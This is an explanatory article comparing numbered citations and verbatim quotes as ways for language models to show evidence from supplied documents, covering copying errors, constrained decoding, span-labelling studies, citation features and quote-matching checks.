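# Citing Sources by Number or by Verbatim Quote in Language Models

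## Two ways for a language model to show its evidence

A language model that answers questions from supplied documents can show its evidence in two ways. It can give a numbered citation, which is a label such as [2] that stands for one of the documents, or a verbatim quote, which copies the supporting words exactly from the source. The model can make different mistakes with each, and the reader has to check them differently.

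### Models, tokens and supplied documents

A language model is a program that takes in text and computes how likely each possible continuation is. To write, it picks one token (a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark), adds it to the text and repeats the process with the longer text. *LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022) describes a Google dialogue model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, whose 1.56 trillion words of training text came to 2.81 trillion tokens. Training adjusts the program until it predicts the next token well. The finished model produces all its output this way, including the characters "[2]" and each word between quotation marks, so the basic procedure is the same whether the model is copying a source or composing new text.

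A program trained like this becomes very good at producing text that sounds right. Thoppilan and colleagues point out that a large model, given the opening sentences of a news article, will continue in a confident journalistic style with no connection to any trustworthy source. In another example, one of them asked LaMDA about the sculptor Rosalie Gascoigne, and the model's draft reply included the claim that she was one of the artists who inspired Miró. But Miró was active from 1918 to the late 1960s, and Gascoigne's first solo exhibitions came in the early 1970s. The claim reads well, and only someone who knows the dates or looks them up will notice the error.

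One common remedy is to put documents into the model's input. A search engine finds them or the user provides them, and software adds their text to the input alongside the question. Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023) do this in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*. Their input begins with an instruction to write an accurate answer, followed by the retrieved texts, each under a heading of the form "Document [1]" with its title. The question comes next, then the word "Answer:", after which the model writes its response. With the instruction and two worked examples included, only about five texts of 100 words each fitted safely into the input of the model they used most.

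A passage is a stretch of source text that carries one such label. It may be a sentence, a paragraph or a whole document, and the choice matters a good deal.

### One answer, cited twice

Take an invented case. A resident wants to know when cars could use the Tarn Street bridge again after its repair, and a search turns up three short passages:

> [1] The council closed the Tarn Street bridge in March 2019, after engineers found cracks in two of its supports.
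>
> [2] The bridge reopened to pedestrians and cyclists in June 2021. Cars returned in October, after the new deck passed a load test.
>
> [3] The repairs cost £4.2 million, a third more than the council had budgeted.

With a numbered citation, the answer might run:

> Cars could use the bridge again from October 2021 [2].

With a verbatim quote:

> Cars could use the bridge again from October 2021: "Cars returned in October, after the new deck passed a load test."

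The resident who gets the number sees a claim and the label "[2]", but not the evidence. Replacing the label with the text it stands for is called the lookup. Software usually does this by opening the passage on a click or printing it under the answer. The model doesn't write what appears, so it can't have altered that text. The resident still has to read the passage and find the relevant part, which takes a few seconds here but would take much longer if the label stood for a forty-page council report.

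The resident who gets the quote sees evidence immediately, next to the claim. But the model generated the quoted words token by token, like the rest of the answer, and nobody has yet compared them with the source. The quote also contains "October" without the year, which is in the preceding sentence that the model left out. The quoted words alone therefore do not establish the claim, even though the claim is right and the quote is exact. The resident has to go back to passage 2 to find the year. The numbered citation looked clumsy, but it referred to the whole passage, including the year.

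### How the formats developed

Pointing at text instead of rewriting it predates the chatbots that made the practice familiar. Lakhotia, Paranjape and colleagues (2020), in *FiD-Ex*, worked on models that had to explain each answer and sometimes fabricated the explanation. They added markers to the input sentences to push the model towards extracting its explanation from the source.

LaMDA gave its users a web address. After the draft about Miró, a further stage of the model sent queries to a search tool, received two snippets from an Australian gallery's website and rewrote the reply. The new version dropped Miró and mentioned that Gascoigne had practised Japanese flower arrangement before turning to sculpture, followed by the address of the gallery page. That is a real improvement, but a reader who opens the page still has to find the relevant sentence. Thoppilan and colleagues measured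 citation accuracy as the share of responses that included an address where the claim needed one, which was 65%. A separate measure assessed whether sources backed the claims.

OpenAI's *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021), published a few weeks before LaMDA, combined quotes and numbers. Its model was trained to browse the web by typing commands, one of which was "Quote:" followed by some text. If that text occurred on the current page, ignoring capitals and spacing, the software stored it with the page's title and domain name. To save tokens, the model could give just the beginning and end of the extract. When browsing ended, the model received the question again with a numbered list of its extracts, and wrote an answer that referred to them by numbers such as [2] or [3].

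A number in a WebGPT answer refers to a few sentences copied from a web page, not to the whole page. In one published sample, about why society treats certain words as "bad", three of the five extracts listed came from the same Vermont Public Radio page. The answer cited only two extracts, both from that page. Nakano and colleagues wanted the extracts mainly so that human judges could assess an answer without doing their own research.

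GopherCite, a DeepMind system described in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022), wrote each claim and its evidence as one string. The claim came first, in angle brackets, followed by the source document's title in round brackets and a quote from that document in square brackets, with percent signs marking the joins. In the paper's example about Scooby-Doo, the claim is "A Great Dane dog.", the title is that of the Scooby-Doo article, and the quote is a sentence that lists the cartoon's four teenagers "and their talking Great Dane named Scooby-Doo". The fixed marks let software split the string and display claim and evidence separately. Software can also use them to detect when a quote has begun and apply constrained decoding, which blocks every next token that would depart from the documents in the input.

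The order of the parts matters too. A model of this kind writes from left to right, and Menick and colleagues express the probability of a whole response as a product:

P(answer, evidence | question, documents) = P(answer | question, documents) × P(evidence | answer, question, documents)

The model writes the claim based on the question and the documents, then writes the title and quote based on those and the claim. This order lets the system find a quote for a claim somebody else wrote, by treating that claim as the start of the string. The drawback is that the quote comes too late to have shaped the claim. In the bridge example, the model has already written "October 2021" when it starts to choose a quote.

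Menick and colleagues wrote sample answers to teach the format, and some of these replace words inside a quote with dots. Doing the same would have fixed the bridge quote, since "The bridge reopened [...] in June 2021. Cars returned in October" includes both the month and the year.

They also argued that giving only a link, as LaMDA does, puts the burden of checking on the user, whereas a user can judge a short quote on the spot.

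Citing passages by bracketed number became a research task of its own with ALCE, the benchmark that Gao and colleagues released in 2023. Bing Chat and Perplexity were already answering questions with references to web pages, but comparing such systems was expensive because it mostly relied on human judges. In ALCE's formal definition of the task, the system receives a question and a collection of passages, and returns statements s₁ to sₙ, each sᵢ with a list Cᵢ of passages from the collection. In practice, a statement is a sentence, and the list holds at most three passage numbers. An answer about American independence might cite [1][2] for the declaration of 1776 and [3] for the Treaty of Paris. ALCE used 100-word passages instead of the entire web pages that Bing Chat cited, partly because people can check short passages more easily.

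### How common each style is

Numbers have won, at least in research papers. Schreieder, Schopf and Färber (2025), in *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation*, reviewed 134 papers on text generation with evidence and sorted them by what the user sees:

| Citation style | What the user sees |
|---|---|
| In-line citation | A reference such as [1][2] directly after the claim |
| Citation report | A separate list of references beside the answer |
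| Passage | The retrieved text beside the answer, with nothing linking it to particular claims |
| Narrative citation | The source named in the running sentence |
| Highlight gradient | Colour on the parts of answer and source that correspond |
| Quote | Verbatim extracts inside the answer |

In-line citations appear in 62% of the papers. The number of papers with them rose from 11 in 2023 to 67 in 2024. Only one paper is in the quotes category.

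That last count understates how common quoting is. Schreieder and colleagues describe GopherCite as a system with in-line citations, although its output format is built around copied text. They also find that 13% of the papers deal with quotation in some form, for instance to train or prompt a model. Their search ended in February 2025, so the survey mostly covers work from 2023 and 2024, and it counts papers, not products or users.

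Newer work still uses quotes. *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* (2026) presents FullCite, a format that requires both a document identifier and a verbatim snippet after every claim. In this format, the bridge answer would carry the label of passage 2 and the sentence about cars. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) tested nine models on backing clinical claims with verbatim quotes. On the strictest count, seven of them supplied a quote that passed the verbatim check for between 94.5% and 99.1% of their claims. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so for 50.1% and GPT-4.1 mini for 34.4%. Some of their quotes were further from the claim than that count allows, and on the loosest count the two models reached 59.7% and 63.2%.

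### References from memory are a different matter

A model can also produce references without being given any documents, and the result may look much the same. A model asked about the bridge without the three passages might name a council report, with a year and a page number, that it has assembled from patterns in its training text. The resident has no list to compare this with, and software has no passage to fetch, so the resident has to find out whether the report exists. Often it does not. In one early test that Schreieder and colleagues cite, only 14% of the references from GPT-3.5 corresponded to real sources.

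People who say that language models make up citations usually mean citations written from memory. The complaint applies less well when the model is given the documents. It can still cite the wrong passage or misquote the right one, but software can compare either output with the supplied text. Most research now uses outside sources. The survey found 126 approaches that bring them in when the model answers, against 25 that rely on knowledge stored in the model.

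### Five questions about a citation

A citation is valid if the passage or wording it cites exists. The bridge question came with three passages, so [4] would be invalid. The quote "Cars returned in November" would also be invalid, because those words appear in none of the passages. A program can check both cases without understanding the text. A valid citation can still be useless, as [3] is for the date on which cars returned.

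The problem with [3] is support, meaning whether the cited text is enough to establish the claim. A supported answer can still be false, as it would be if the council's own page had the month wrong and the answer cited it. Menick and colleagues report that GopherCite, asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, answered "wings" and quoted a page containing the slogan. Human raters marked the answer as supported.

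Citations also differ in granularity, the amount of text each one covers. Label 2 covers two sentences and the quote covers one, and that difference determined whether the year was included. Labels in published systems mostly cover more text than those in the bridge case. In the survey, 43% of the papers cite whole documents, 40% cite paragraphs, and 12% cite individual sentences.

It is harder to tell whether the model relied on the source it cites. A model could take the bridge's reopening date from its training text and add [2] because passage 2 happens to agree. Gao and colleagues deliberately built a system that does something close to this. The model answers with no passages in its input, and a search program then attaches the best-matching passage to each statement. A reader cannot tell this from the finished page. Quoting does not solve the problem either. Menick and colleagues state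 that their method does not try to guarantee that the quote reflects the reason the model made the claim.

The final question is whether a person can check the evidence with the time and knowledge they have. The resident with the number must open passage 2 and read two sentences. The resident with the quote reads one sentence in the answer, but still has to open passage 2 to find the year.

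## Choosing a number and copying a passage as tasks for the model

A model that answers first and cites afterwards has two tasks, which correspond to the two factors in Menick and colleagues' equation for GopherCite. The first factor, P(answer | question, documents), covers writing the claim. The citation format makes little difference to this factor, at least for the first claim in an answer, but later claims follow earlier citations and can depend on them. The second factor, P(evidence | answer, question, documents), is the probability of the evidence once the claim is written. For this factor, choosing a number and copying a passage are very different tasks.

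### One choice or forty

If the input contains N numbered passages and the model cites one of them, the evidence factor is a single choice among N labels. To choose correctly, the model has to identify which passage supports the claim and which label precedes that passage.

For a quote of T tokens, w₁ to w_T, the factor becomes a product. With C as shorthand for the answer, the question and the documents:

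P(quote | C) = P(w₁ | C) × P(w₂ | w₁, C) × … × P(w_T | w₁ … w_T−1, C) × P(stop | w₁ … w_T, C)

The model has to find the right place in the source, keep its place for T steps and end the quote at the right word. A mistake in any of these makes the quote wrong.

Choosing among 20 equally likely passages takes log₂ 20, or about 4.3 bits, where a bit is the information in one choice between two equally likely options. Writing the label takes a few tokens. A verbatim quote requires every token to be right. As a simplification, assume that the model copies each token correctly 99% of the time, independently of the others. The chance of an exact quote is then 0.99⁴⁰, or about 67%, for 40 tokens and about 37% for 100. For 99 out of 100 forty-token quotes to be exact, the model could get only about one token in 4,000 wrong.

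Quoting also makes the output longer. If a label like [7] takes three tokens, ten numbered citations add 30 tokens, while ten 40-token quotes add 400, or about 420 with the quotation marks.

The extra tokens in a quote make citation errors easier to catch and correct. If a model writes [12] where it should have written [11], a reader can't detect the error from the output alone, because both labels are on the list. A quote with one wrong word still shares the rest of its words with the source, so software can usually find where it came from. This is possible because quotes are very redundant. Forty tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 32,000 could encode up to about 600 bits, far more than anyone needs to locate a sentence in a document.

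### How copying goes wrong

The assumption that copying errors are independent and equally likely at every token is convenient but false. *When Copying Is Hard* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) examined a small model, Qwen3-8B, as it copied, subtracting the strongest rival token's score from the correct source token's score at each step. For most tokens the gap was large, so there was no risk of error. The errors clustered at the few points where the gap was close to zero.

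Some of those points lie in the middle of a quote. In one example, a model copying a random security key wrote a lower-case p for a capital P but got every character around it right. Others lie at the edges. Asked for the full description of a laboratory procedure, the model stopped after the first sentence, at a full stop that looked like a natural end, and left out the sentence about control cells. It can also continue past the end of the intended passage. It is therefore more realistic to treat most of the forty steps as safe and a few as risky, nearly always including the end, than to treat them all as equally risky.

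A model can also lose its place while copying a passage. *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* (Wen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways to find the next token of a copy. A model could track its position and fetch the 51st token of the source when it is about to write the 51st token of the copy. Or it could search the source for the last few tokens it wrote and write whatever follows them. The second method is easier for a standard network to learn, and it works well unless the same few tokens occur in more than one place in the source.

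To test this, Wen and colleagues took a short block of symbols, repeated it until the string was 1,000 symbols long, and then flipped some of the symbols at random. The more blocks they left intact, the less often the models copied the string exactly. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro all failed on a substantial share of the strings, although the strings fitted easily into their input. The researchers also found traces of both methods at once inside a small network they trained.

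Ordinary prose repeats itself much less than these strings, so the result is a poor guide to how often a model misquotes a news article. It is more relevant to contracts and tables, where wording often repeats. If six clauses open with the same dozen words, a model that finds its place by matching recent words could continue copying from the wrong clause.

### Forcing the words to be real

Constrained decoding deals with wrong words by making them impossible. Before each token, software works out which tokens would keep the output valid. It sets the probability of every other token to zero and scales up the rest so that they again add up to one. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, give the rule as a formula, which comes down to this:

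P_constrained(w) = P(w) / Z if w is allowed, and 0 if it is not

Here Z is the total probability that the model gave to the allowed tokens.

In the Tarn Street bridge example, suppose the model has opened a quotation mark and written "The". Capitalized "The" occurs once in each of the three passages, at the start, followed by "council", "bridge" and "repairs" respectively. Say the model assigns 55% to "bridge", 25% to "reopening", 10% to "repairs", 5% to "council" and 5% to everything else. No passage contains "The reopening" or any of the other continuations, so the software rules them out. The remaining probabilities total 70%, and dividing each by 0.70 gives "bridge" 79%, "repairs" 14% and "council" 7%. If the model now writes "bridge", the only continuation in the source is "reopened". From here on, the software lets the model either write the next word of passage 2 or close the quotation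 mark.

Semin, Dušek and Kasner (2026), in *Strategies for Span Labeling with Large Language Models*, built a version of this called LogitMatch. It does not constrain the model's output until it reaches a field for quoted text. The first token in that field can be any token from the input, and after that the model can only continue copying from that point in the input or end the quote.

Copying is complicated because the same text can split into tokens in more than one way. The input might contain "Hello." as "Hello" and a full stop, while the model starts its copy with "Hel". A rule that allowed only the next input token would block this correct copy, so LogitMatch allows every token that matches the start of the remaining text. It also has to recognise tokens that combine the closing quotation mark with a comma or a line break.

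Nguyen and colleagues prove that forcing the output cannot lower the chance of the right answer, provided the right answer is among the allowed ones and the prompt, format and preceding reasoning stay the same. This is because the constrained probability of a full answer is its original probability divided by the product of the Zs from each step, and no Z exceeds 1. In their experiments with eleven open models, on mathematics and letter puzzles rather than citation, constrained output matched or beat free output under equal conditions. They trace most of the harm that earlier studies reported to differences in prompts and formats.

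The proviso matters for quotes, though, because a constraint that rules out the best evidence forces the model to use weaker evidence. A good quote about the bridge was "The bridge reopened [...] in June 2021. Cars returned in October", but LogitMatch would forbid it because the words are not one continuous stretch of the source.

The software also needs the model's probabilities at every step, and companies that offer models over the internet often do not provide them. Semin and colleagues could not run LogitMatch on OpenAI's GPT-5-mini for this reason. *A Unifying Scheme for Extractive Content Selection Tasks* (2025) gives the same reason for letting the model copy freely and matching its output to the source afterwards.

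### A forced quote is a finer pointer

When software guarantees the wording, the model still writes out the quote but only chooses where it starts and ends. In the bridge example, the first two words determined where the quote started, and after that the model only decided whether to continue or stop. A forced quote is therefore a pointer, like a number, but it can point to many more places.

A document of 4,096 tokens contains 4,096 × 4,097 / 2, or about 8.4 million, contiguous spans. If all are equally likely, picking one takes 23 bits. If the same document had 160 numbered sentences, picking one would take a little over 7 bits. Real choices are easier, since hardly anyone wants a quote that starts in the middle of one sentence and ends in the middle of the next. Even so, a forced quote requires a much more precise decision than a number does, and the constraint doesn't help the model make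 it.

Zhang and colleagues tested this directly by blocking every continuation that did not match the source in three small models. Averaged over four kinds of text, the share of exact copies went from 51.9% to 51.6%. It rose from 77% to 89% on computer code but fell from 14% to zero on contracts, because the task required the clauses inside a data format with its own rules for special characters, which the constraint could not handle. It hardly changed for scientific articles and random keys. A small trained add-on that adjusts the scores at the doubtful points, including the end of the copied stretch, raised the average to 70.3%.

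*PEER* (2022) describes a text-editing model that could also quote from a document to justify a claim. The basic model could not quote at all without constraints on its output and a prompt that began the quote. With both, its quotes came from the document, but it scored no better than a baseline that took the document's opening words. Only a version trained on synthetic documents clearly beat that baseline.

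The FullCite format requires both a document identifier and a snippet, so we can roughly compare how well a model chooses each within the same answers. *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* reports that Qwen3-8B, with prompting alone, scored 58 out of 100 for citing the right documents and 6 for citing the right snippets on biomedical questions. Constrained decoding raised the snippet score to 17 but lowered the document score to 43. The two scores are not directly comparable, because each question had only five documents on average and a snippet loses marks whenever its boundaries differ from the annotator's. Even so, the wide gap is consistent with there being far more possible snippets than documents to choose from.

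Choosing a whole document by number also has a weakness, since 81.8% of the citations in the same biomedical test went to the first two of the five documents.

FullCite also tries a looser alternative to constrained decoding. The model copies freely, and software then replaces its quote with the most similar stretch of the cited document, if the word overlap is at least 0.7. This relies on the redundancy in a quote, which can still identify a passage when some of its words are wrong. On general-knowledge questions, the method raised Qwen3-8B's snippet score from 13 to 62, compared with 55 for constrained decoding. The replacement step cannot explain all of the improvement, because the document score also rose, from 34 to 81, and matching snippets does not correct a wrong document. With Gemma 3 12B, the method lowered the snippet score on the biomedical questions from 29 to 21.

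### Tagging, indexing and matching

Semin and colleagues asked more generally how a model that can only write text should refer to a part of its input. They found that researchers had been using ad hoc methods, which they sorted into three families. In tagging, the model rewrites the whole input with markers around the relevant parts. In indexing, it gives the positions where a part begins and ends. In matching, it copies out only the relevant part, and software searches for it in the input. Indexing resembles citing by number, and matching works like a verbatim quote.

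They compared the families on four tasks:

- finding names of people, places and organisations in 13 languages;
- finding grammatical errors in texts by learners of English;
- finding errors in machine translations;
- finding patterns in strings of about 100 random words, where the same words often recur.

The score runs from 0 to 100 and measures how many characters the model's spans share with the correct ones, counting only spans with the right category. Four open models took part, each with five random seeds, and GPT-5-mini was an extra. These are the results for Qwen3-8B with its step-by-step reasoning switched off:

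| How the model refers to a span | Names | Grammar errors | Translation errors | Patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tags in a full copy | 73.3 | 27.2 | 10.2 | 40.2 |
| Character positions | 19.1 | 10.4 | 7.5 | 34.1 |
| Character positions, with numbers inserted in the input | 33.7 | 11.0 | 7.5 | 45.4 |
| Copied span | 74.1 | 12.1 | 11.4 | 42.8 |
| Copied span, plus which occurrence | 73.0 | 15.4 | 11.9 | 70.1 |
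| Copied span under LogitMatch | 73.3 | 17.4 | 11.2 | 40.1 |

Models do badly in every setting when they have to identify a passage by character positions alone. A model reads tokens, not characters, and nothing in its input marks that a word starts at character 247, for example, so it has to estimate. Semin and colleagues describe the results as informed guesses. In one example, the model marked a translation error with a range that began and ended in the middle of words.

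Writing the positions into the input helps, sometimes a lot. It raised Llama 3.3 70B's score on names from 27.7 to 70.0. Qwen3-8B gained less, and the method stayed far behind copying on that task. Semin and colleagues suspect that numbers scattered through a sentence interfere with how the model processes its meaning, but they did not test this. If they are right, the effect should be milder for numbered citations, which put one label before a passage instead of one before every word. Numbered citations also don't require the model to work out an end position.

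With reasoning switched on, Qwen3-8B scored 78.5 on names with inserted numbers, up from 33.7, and 93.5 on patterns, the best result of any method with that model. It could work out positions before it answered, but its outputs were much longer. Poor results for numbers from models that answer straight away may therefore not carry over to models that reason first.

Copying fails for a different reason. Models tend to correct the text they copy, fixing typos, changing capitals and sometimes replacing a false statement with a true one. Training has taught the model that the normal spelling is likely, so it may write that spelling even when the source has an odd one. One input in the study had spaces around the hyphen in the name of a French town, "Saint - Gaudens", and Llama wrote "Saint-Gaudens". Any reader would accept that, but a program looking for an exact match wouldn't find it in the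 source.

The grammar task shows this best, because the model has to copy mistakes exactly to point them out. On that task, LogitMatch raised Qwen3-8B's score from 12.1 to 17.4 and that of Mistral's 24-billion-parameter model from 15.5 to 23.0. The benefit is less clear for names, which models also tidy, because the scores of both Qwen3-8B and Llama fell slightly.

Constraining the model to copy words from the source does not help when those words occur more than once. If the model copies "the" from a text that contains it thirty times, the copy is exact but doesn't show which instance is meant. Asking the model to also specify the occurrence raised Qwen3-8B's pattern score from 42.8 to 70.1. This adds indexing to copying, so it depends on the model's ability to count. Evidence quotes are usually long enough to be unique, except in documents that reuse whole sentences.

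The spans in this study averaged between 4 and 14 characters, much shorter than a sentence of evidence, and copying longer quotes takes more output. Semin and colleagues also calculated the output length of their formats in characters. With n characters of input and m spans of average length l, tagging takes n + 28m characters, indexing takes 17m and matching takes 13 + m(29 + l). For ten spans of 160 characters in a document of 16,000, that is 16,280 characters for tagging, 170 for indexing and 1,903 for matching.

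Tagging did best overall, but it requires the model to copy the whole text, which makes it a poor way to cite from long documents. Its lead may also be partly due to lenient software. When a model's copy of the input differed from the original, the program looked for the tagged words near their expected position. *SEER* (Sampath, Aran and Provost, 2025) used a stricter rule. It had models either list the phrases that express emotion or mark them in a full copy of the text, and any deviation in the copy earned a score of zero. Under that rule, marking scored lower than listing, by about 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1 for models with 14 to 32 billion parameters and by about 0.2 for the largest models.

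### What the model writes and what the reader sees

These tasks concern the model's output, which may differ from what the reader sees. When the model cites a passage by number, software can look up the passage and show the reader a verbatim quote. The model can also copy a sentence, which software then finds in the source and replaces with a numbered link to it.

Lookup combines the short output of a number with the exact wording of a quote. Before the big companies offered it, developers had to build it themselves. The programmer Simon Willison credits Matt Yeung with describing the pattern as Deterministic Quoting, and says it takes sophisticated prompts and complicated code to implement.

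Anthropic offers lookup as a feature for developers who use its Claude models, documented in *Citations*. The developer sends documents with citations switched on. Software splits plain text and PDFs into sentences, or the developer supplies ready-made chunks. Claude marks the citations in its answer in an internal format, which the documentation does not describe. Software then converts those marks and attaches the cited text, document number and location to each claim. The location is a range of characters for plain text, pages for a PDF, or chunks for material the developer has divided up.

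In the documentation's example, the document reads "The grass is green. The sky is blue." The claim that the grass is green comes back with the first sentence and the character range 0 to 20. The program has already cut the text into sentences and can work out where each one starts, so the model does not have to count characters, unlike in the span-labelling study, where character indexing went very badly. The model can cite several consecutive sentences together, but nothing smaller than one chunk (here, a sentence).

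Anthropic does not count the returned text as output, or as input when the developer sends it back in the next turn. The chunking and some added instructions slightly increase the number of input tokens.

An earlier version of Anthropic's documentation said that citations are "guaranteed to contain valid pointers to the provided documents". This guarantee is credible because software extracts the quoted text, but a valid pointer can still lead to the wrong sentence, and a claim can have no citation at all. The current documentation tells developers who extract data to check that every field has at least one citation, because the system does not guarantee it.

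A lookup reproduces the extracted text exactly, including any errors, so the quotation can look strange. Anthropic's *Citations* (2024), a page of worked examples since updated for newer models, includes a question about one of the company's own research papers. In the quoted text that comes back, the hyphen in "self-improvement" has been replaced by an invisible control character, left over from extracting the text from the PDF. A model copying the sentence would probably have restored the hyphen.

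Anthropic also makes claims about quality, which are much harder to assess. The worked examples report higher recall and precision than prompt-based techniques, and the earlier documentation said that the feature was significantly more likely to cite the most relevant quotes, but neither gives figures. The current documentation has dropped the comparison. The announcement (Anthropic, 2025) reports an increase in "recall accuracy" of up to 15% over most custom implementations, based on internal evaluations, but gives no data or method. It also quotes the chief executive of Endex, a financial software company that uses the feature, who said that source hallucinations and formatting problems fell from 10% to 0%.

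Even if the claims are accurate, they do not show that choosing a number works better than copying a passage. According to Slashdot's *Anthropic Builds RAG Directly Into Claude Models With New Citations API*, Alex Albert of Anthropic said that Claude had been trained to cite sources for some time before the launch. An advantage over custom prompts could come from that training, from how the software divides the documents, or from weaknesses in the custom prompts.

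### The missing comparison

A controlled test of the two formats would use the same model, questions and passages, with the same amount of text allowed per citation and the same instructions about how much to cite. The only difference would be whether the model cited passages by number or by copying their words. Such experiments are hard to find.

*SafeLLM* (Ive, Jozsa and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. It asked models for the parts of a medical guideline that answer a question. The model either copied out the sentences or gave line numbers, which software used to print the lines. Both kinds of answer consisted entirely of guideline text, so there was no separate claim to support. The study compared the words in each answer with those in a reference answer. Recall is the share of the reference that the answer contains, and precision is the share of the answer that appears in the reference.

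| Guidelines and model | Words returned: lines / copying | Recall: lines / copying | Precision: lines / copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short hospital guidelines, gpt-oss-120b | 109 / 45 | 94% / 83% | 54% / 79% |
| Long national guidelines, DeepSeek-V3 | 223 / 66 | 89% / 86% | 28% / 64% |
| Long national guidelines, GPT-5-mini | 441 / 69 | 94% / 89% | 15% / 59% |

Ive and colleagues conclude that line numbers work best, judging by recall. That is reasonable in a hospital, where a missing dose or warning can do more harm than an extra paragraph. But copying scored higher in all of these tests on the measure that combines recall and precision.

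It is unclear how much of this is due to the format. The line-number task was to find the minimal set of lines, but its answers were two to seven times as long as the copied ones, and longer answers tend to have higher recall and lower precision in any format. The reference answers for the short guidelines were also selections of lines, which suits a method that returns lines. Three clinicians later reviewed the line-number answers from gpt-oss-120b and found no major omissions in 96 questions and some surplus material in 29% of the answers. They did not review the copied answers, so the two formats cannot be compared on these measures. The format may still have contributed, because a model that gives line numbers can add another paragraph with a few tokens, while a model that copies has to write out every word.

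Differences in the amount of cited text skew another comparison. *Attribute First, then Generate* (2024) presents a method that selects spans from the sources, using constrained decoding in its trained versions, and then writes a text based on them. In summaries of several documents, numbered citations in the style of ALCE scored 88.7 out of 100 on an automatic measure of support, and the prompted version of the new method scored 79.5. But each number referred to a whole document, which offers far more text in which to find support than a few selected words. When the measure used the full sentences around those words instead, one trained version's score rose from 48.9 to 83.9, although its output was unchanged.

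## Whether the citation exists: invalid numbers and altered quotes

### Testing a number and testing a quote

If the input has N passages, a numbered citation is valid when its label is a whole number from 1 to N. Software finds the label in the answer and checks that the number is in this range. The test gives a definite yes or no, and any two programmers would write it much the same way.

A quote is valid if its words occur in the source it names, but programmers have to decide what counts as occurring. The strictest test requires every character to match, so it rejects a quote with a straight apostrophe where the source has a curly one. *Verifiable by Construction* therefore accepts two looser kinds of match. A normalized match ignores capitals, extra spaces, the style of dashes and quotation marks, and leftover page formatting such as bullets and reference markers. An elided match lets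 the model replace words in the middle with an ellipsis. The software ignores fragments shorter than ten characters, then checks that at least two fragments remain and that they all appear in the source in the same order. For example, "The bridge reopened ... in June 2021. Cars returned in October" would pass if the source contained both fragments in that order.

Other programs accept any quote that is similar enough to the source text. *OpenNovelty* (2026) describes a system that checks whether earlier papers undermine a new paper's claim to novelty. The system measures the similarity of two texts as twice the number of matching tokens divided by the total number of tokens in both. It treats a quote as verified if a confidence score based on such matches exceeds 0.6. *Models for minimalist RAG* (2026) uses the same matching routine and labels a quote "exact" at 0.8 or above.

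These thresholds can let important errors through. "Cars returned in November, after the new deck passed a load test" differs from the source sentence in one word out of twelve, so the similarity of the two sentences is 2 × 11 / 24, or 0.92. A program with a threshold of 0.8 would label the quote exact, even though the wrong word is the month, which the resident had asked about. An exact quote can also score too low. The code in *Models for minimalist RAG* compares a quote with a whole passage, so a perfect 20-word quote from a 100-word passage would score about 2 × 20 / 120, or 0.33, and be labeled inaccurate. Readers therefore need to know the matching rule to interpret a match rate.

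### Formatting, paraphrase and invention

Quotes can fail an exact match for very different reasons. A model might write "load-test" with a hyphen that the source lacks. It might write "Cars came back in October, once the new deck had passed a load test", which is a fair paraphrase. Or it might write "Cars returned in October, after two failed load tests", which is an invention. An exact-match check rejects all three, and a person or another model has to tell them apart.

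In *VETSCORE*, Kartáč, Tovarys and colleagues (2026) classified such failures in six models. They used 67 questions based on queries to a working veterinary service, such as whether long-term painkillers are safe for cats with osteoarthritis. For each question, a search tool supplied up to ten articles from PubMed, a database of biomedical papers. The models had to follow every claim with an excerpt and a source ID that included line numbers, such as journal_abc12345:L45-46. The 402 answers averaged 31.5 excerpts each, and a typical excerpt was 128 characters long.

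Software looked for each excerpt on the cited lines and then anywhere in the cited source. A second version of the search allowed ellipses. Gemini 3.1 Pro sorted the excerpts that still had no match into formatting differences, faithful paraphrases and fabrications. On 100 excerpts that the researchers labelled by hand, it agreed with them 89% of the time. These are the results, as percentages of each model's excerpts:

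| Model | Exact, on the cited lines | Exact, anywhere in the source | Plus ellipses and formatting differences | Plus faithful paraphrases | Source ID does not exist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 93.3 | 94.1 | 98.3 | 99.8 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88.5 | 89.6 | 96.6 | 99.7 | 0 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 84.4 | 87.3 | 93.8 | 98.3 | 0.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 80.2 | 80.7 | 96.5 | 99.3 | under 0.1 |
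| DeepSeek V3.2 | 71.4 | 77.0 | 91.0 | 98.1 | 0.2 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 41.5 | 49.7 | 62.1 | 85.5 | 2.1 |

Excluding formatting differences and paraphrases, five of the six models each fabricated at most 1.9% of their excerpts. Mistral Small 4 fabricated more than 14% and paraphrased another 23%. GPT-5.4 ranks fourth on exact matches, mainly because it shortened so many quotes. Its match rate on the cited lines rises from 80% to 93% when the software allows ellipses.

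The small differences in the table are weak evidence. Claude Opus 4.6's rate falls by about a point when the software allows ellipses, which shouldn't happen if the second search is just a more lenient version of the first. Gemini 3.1 Pro also judged its own failures, though its lead in exact matches comes from the string search, not from those judgments.

Prompting may account for some of the failures. The veterinary prompt instructed the models to quote text that supports the claim but did not require exact wording. The prompt in *Verifiable by Construction* did require it, and the paper's expanded version, which tested fourteen models, reported higher pass rates. Eleven of the models produced quotes that passed the check in at least 94.5% of their citations. Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash reached 100%, and Gemini did so without needing the looser rules. The lowest rates were 66.2%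 for GPT-4.1 mini and 69.0% for Claude Haiku 4.5, and fewer than half of Haiku's quotes matched character for character.

Both studies tested GPT-5.4. Its quotes matched the source exactly in 94.3% of clinical citations and 80.7% of veterinary ones, and none of its clinical quotes needed the rule for ellipses. The studies used different sources as well as different prompts, so the prompt may not explain the whole gap.

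Exact copying was much harder for models in 2022. Menick and colleagues first tried to get verbatim quotes from their 280-billion-parameter model by showing it examples in the prompt. The model found decent evidence but often copied it inexactly, especially in longer quotes. After they trained it briefly on 5,151 answers that human raters had approved, it quoted perfectly about 75% of the time on examples it had not seen in training, without constrained decoding.

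### What a closed list guarantees

The main argument for numbered citations is that they prevent invented sources from reaching the reader. Software compiles a fixed list of sources before the model begins to write, so every source on the list exists. If the model cites a number that isn't on the list, software rejects it.

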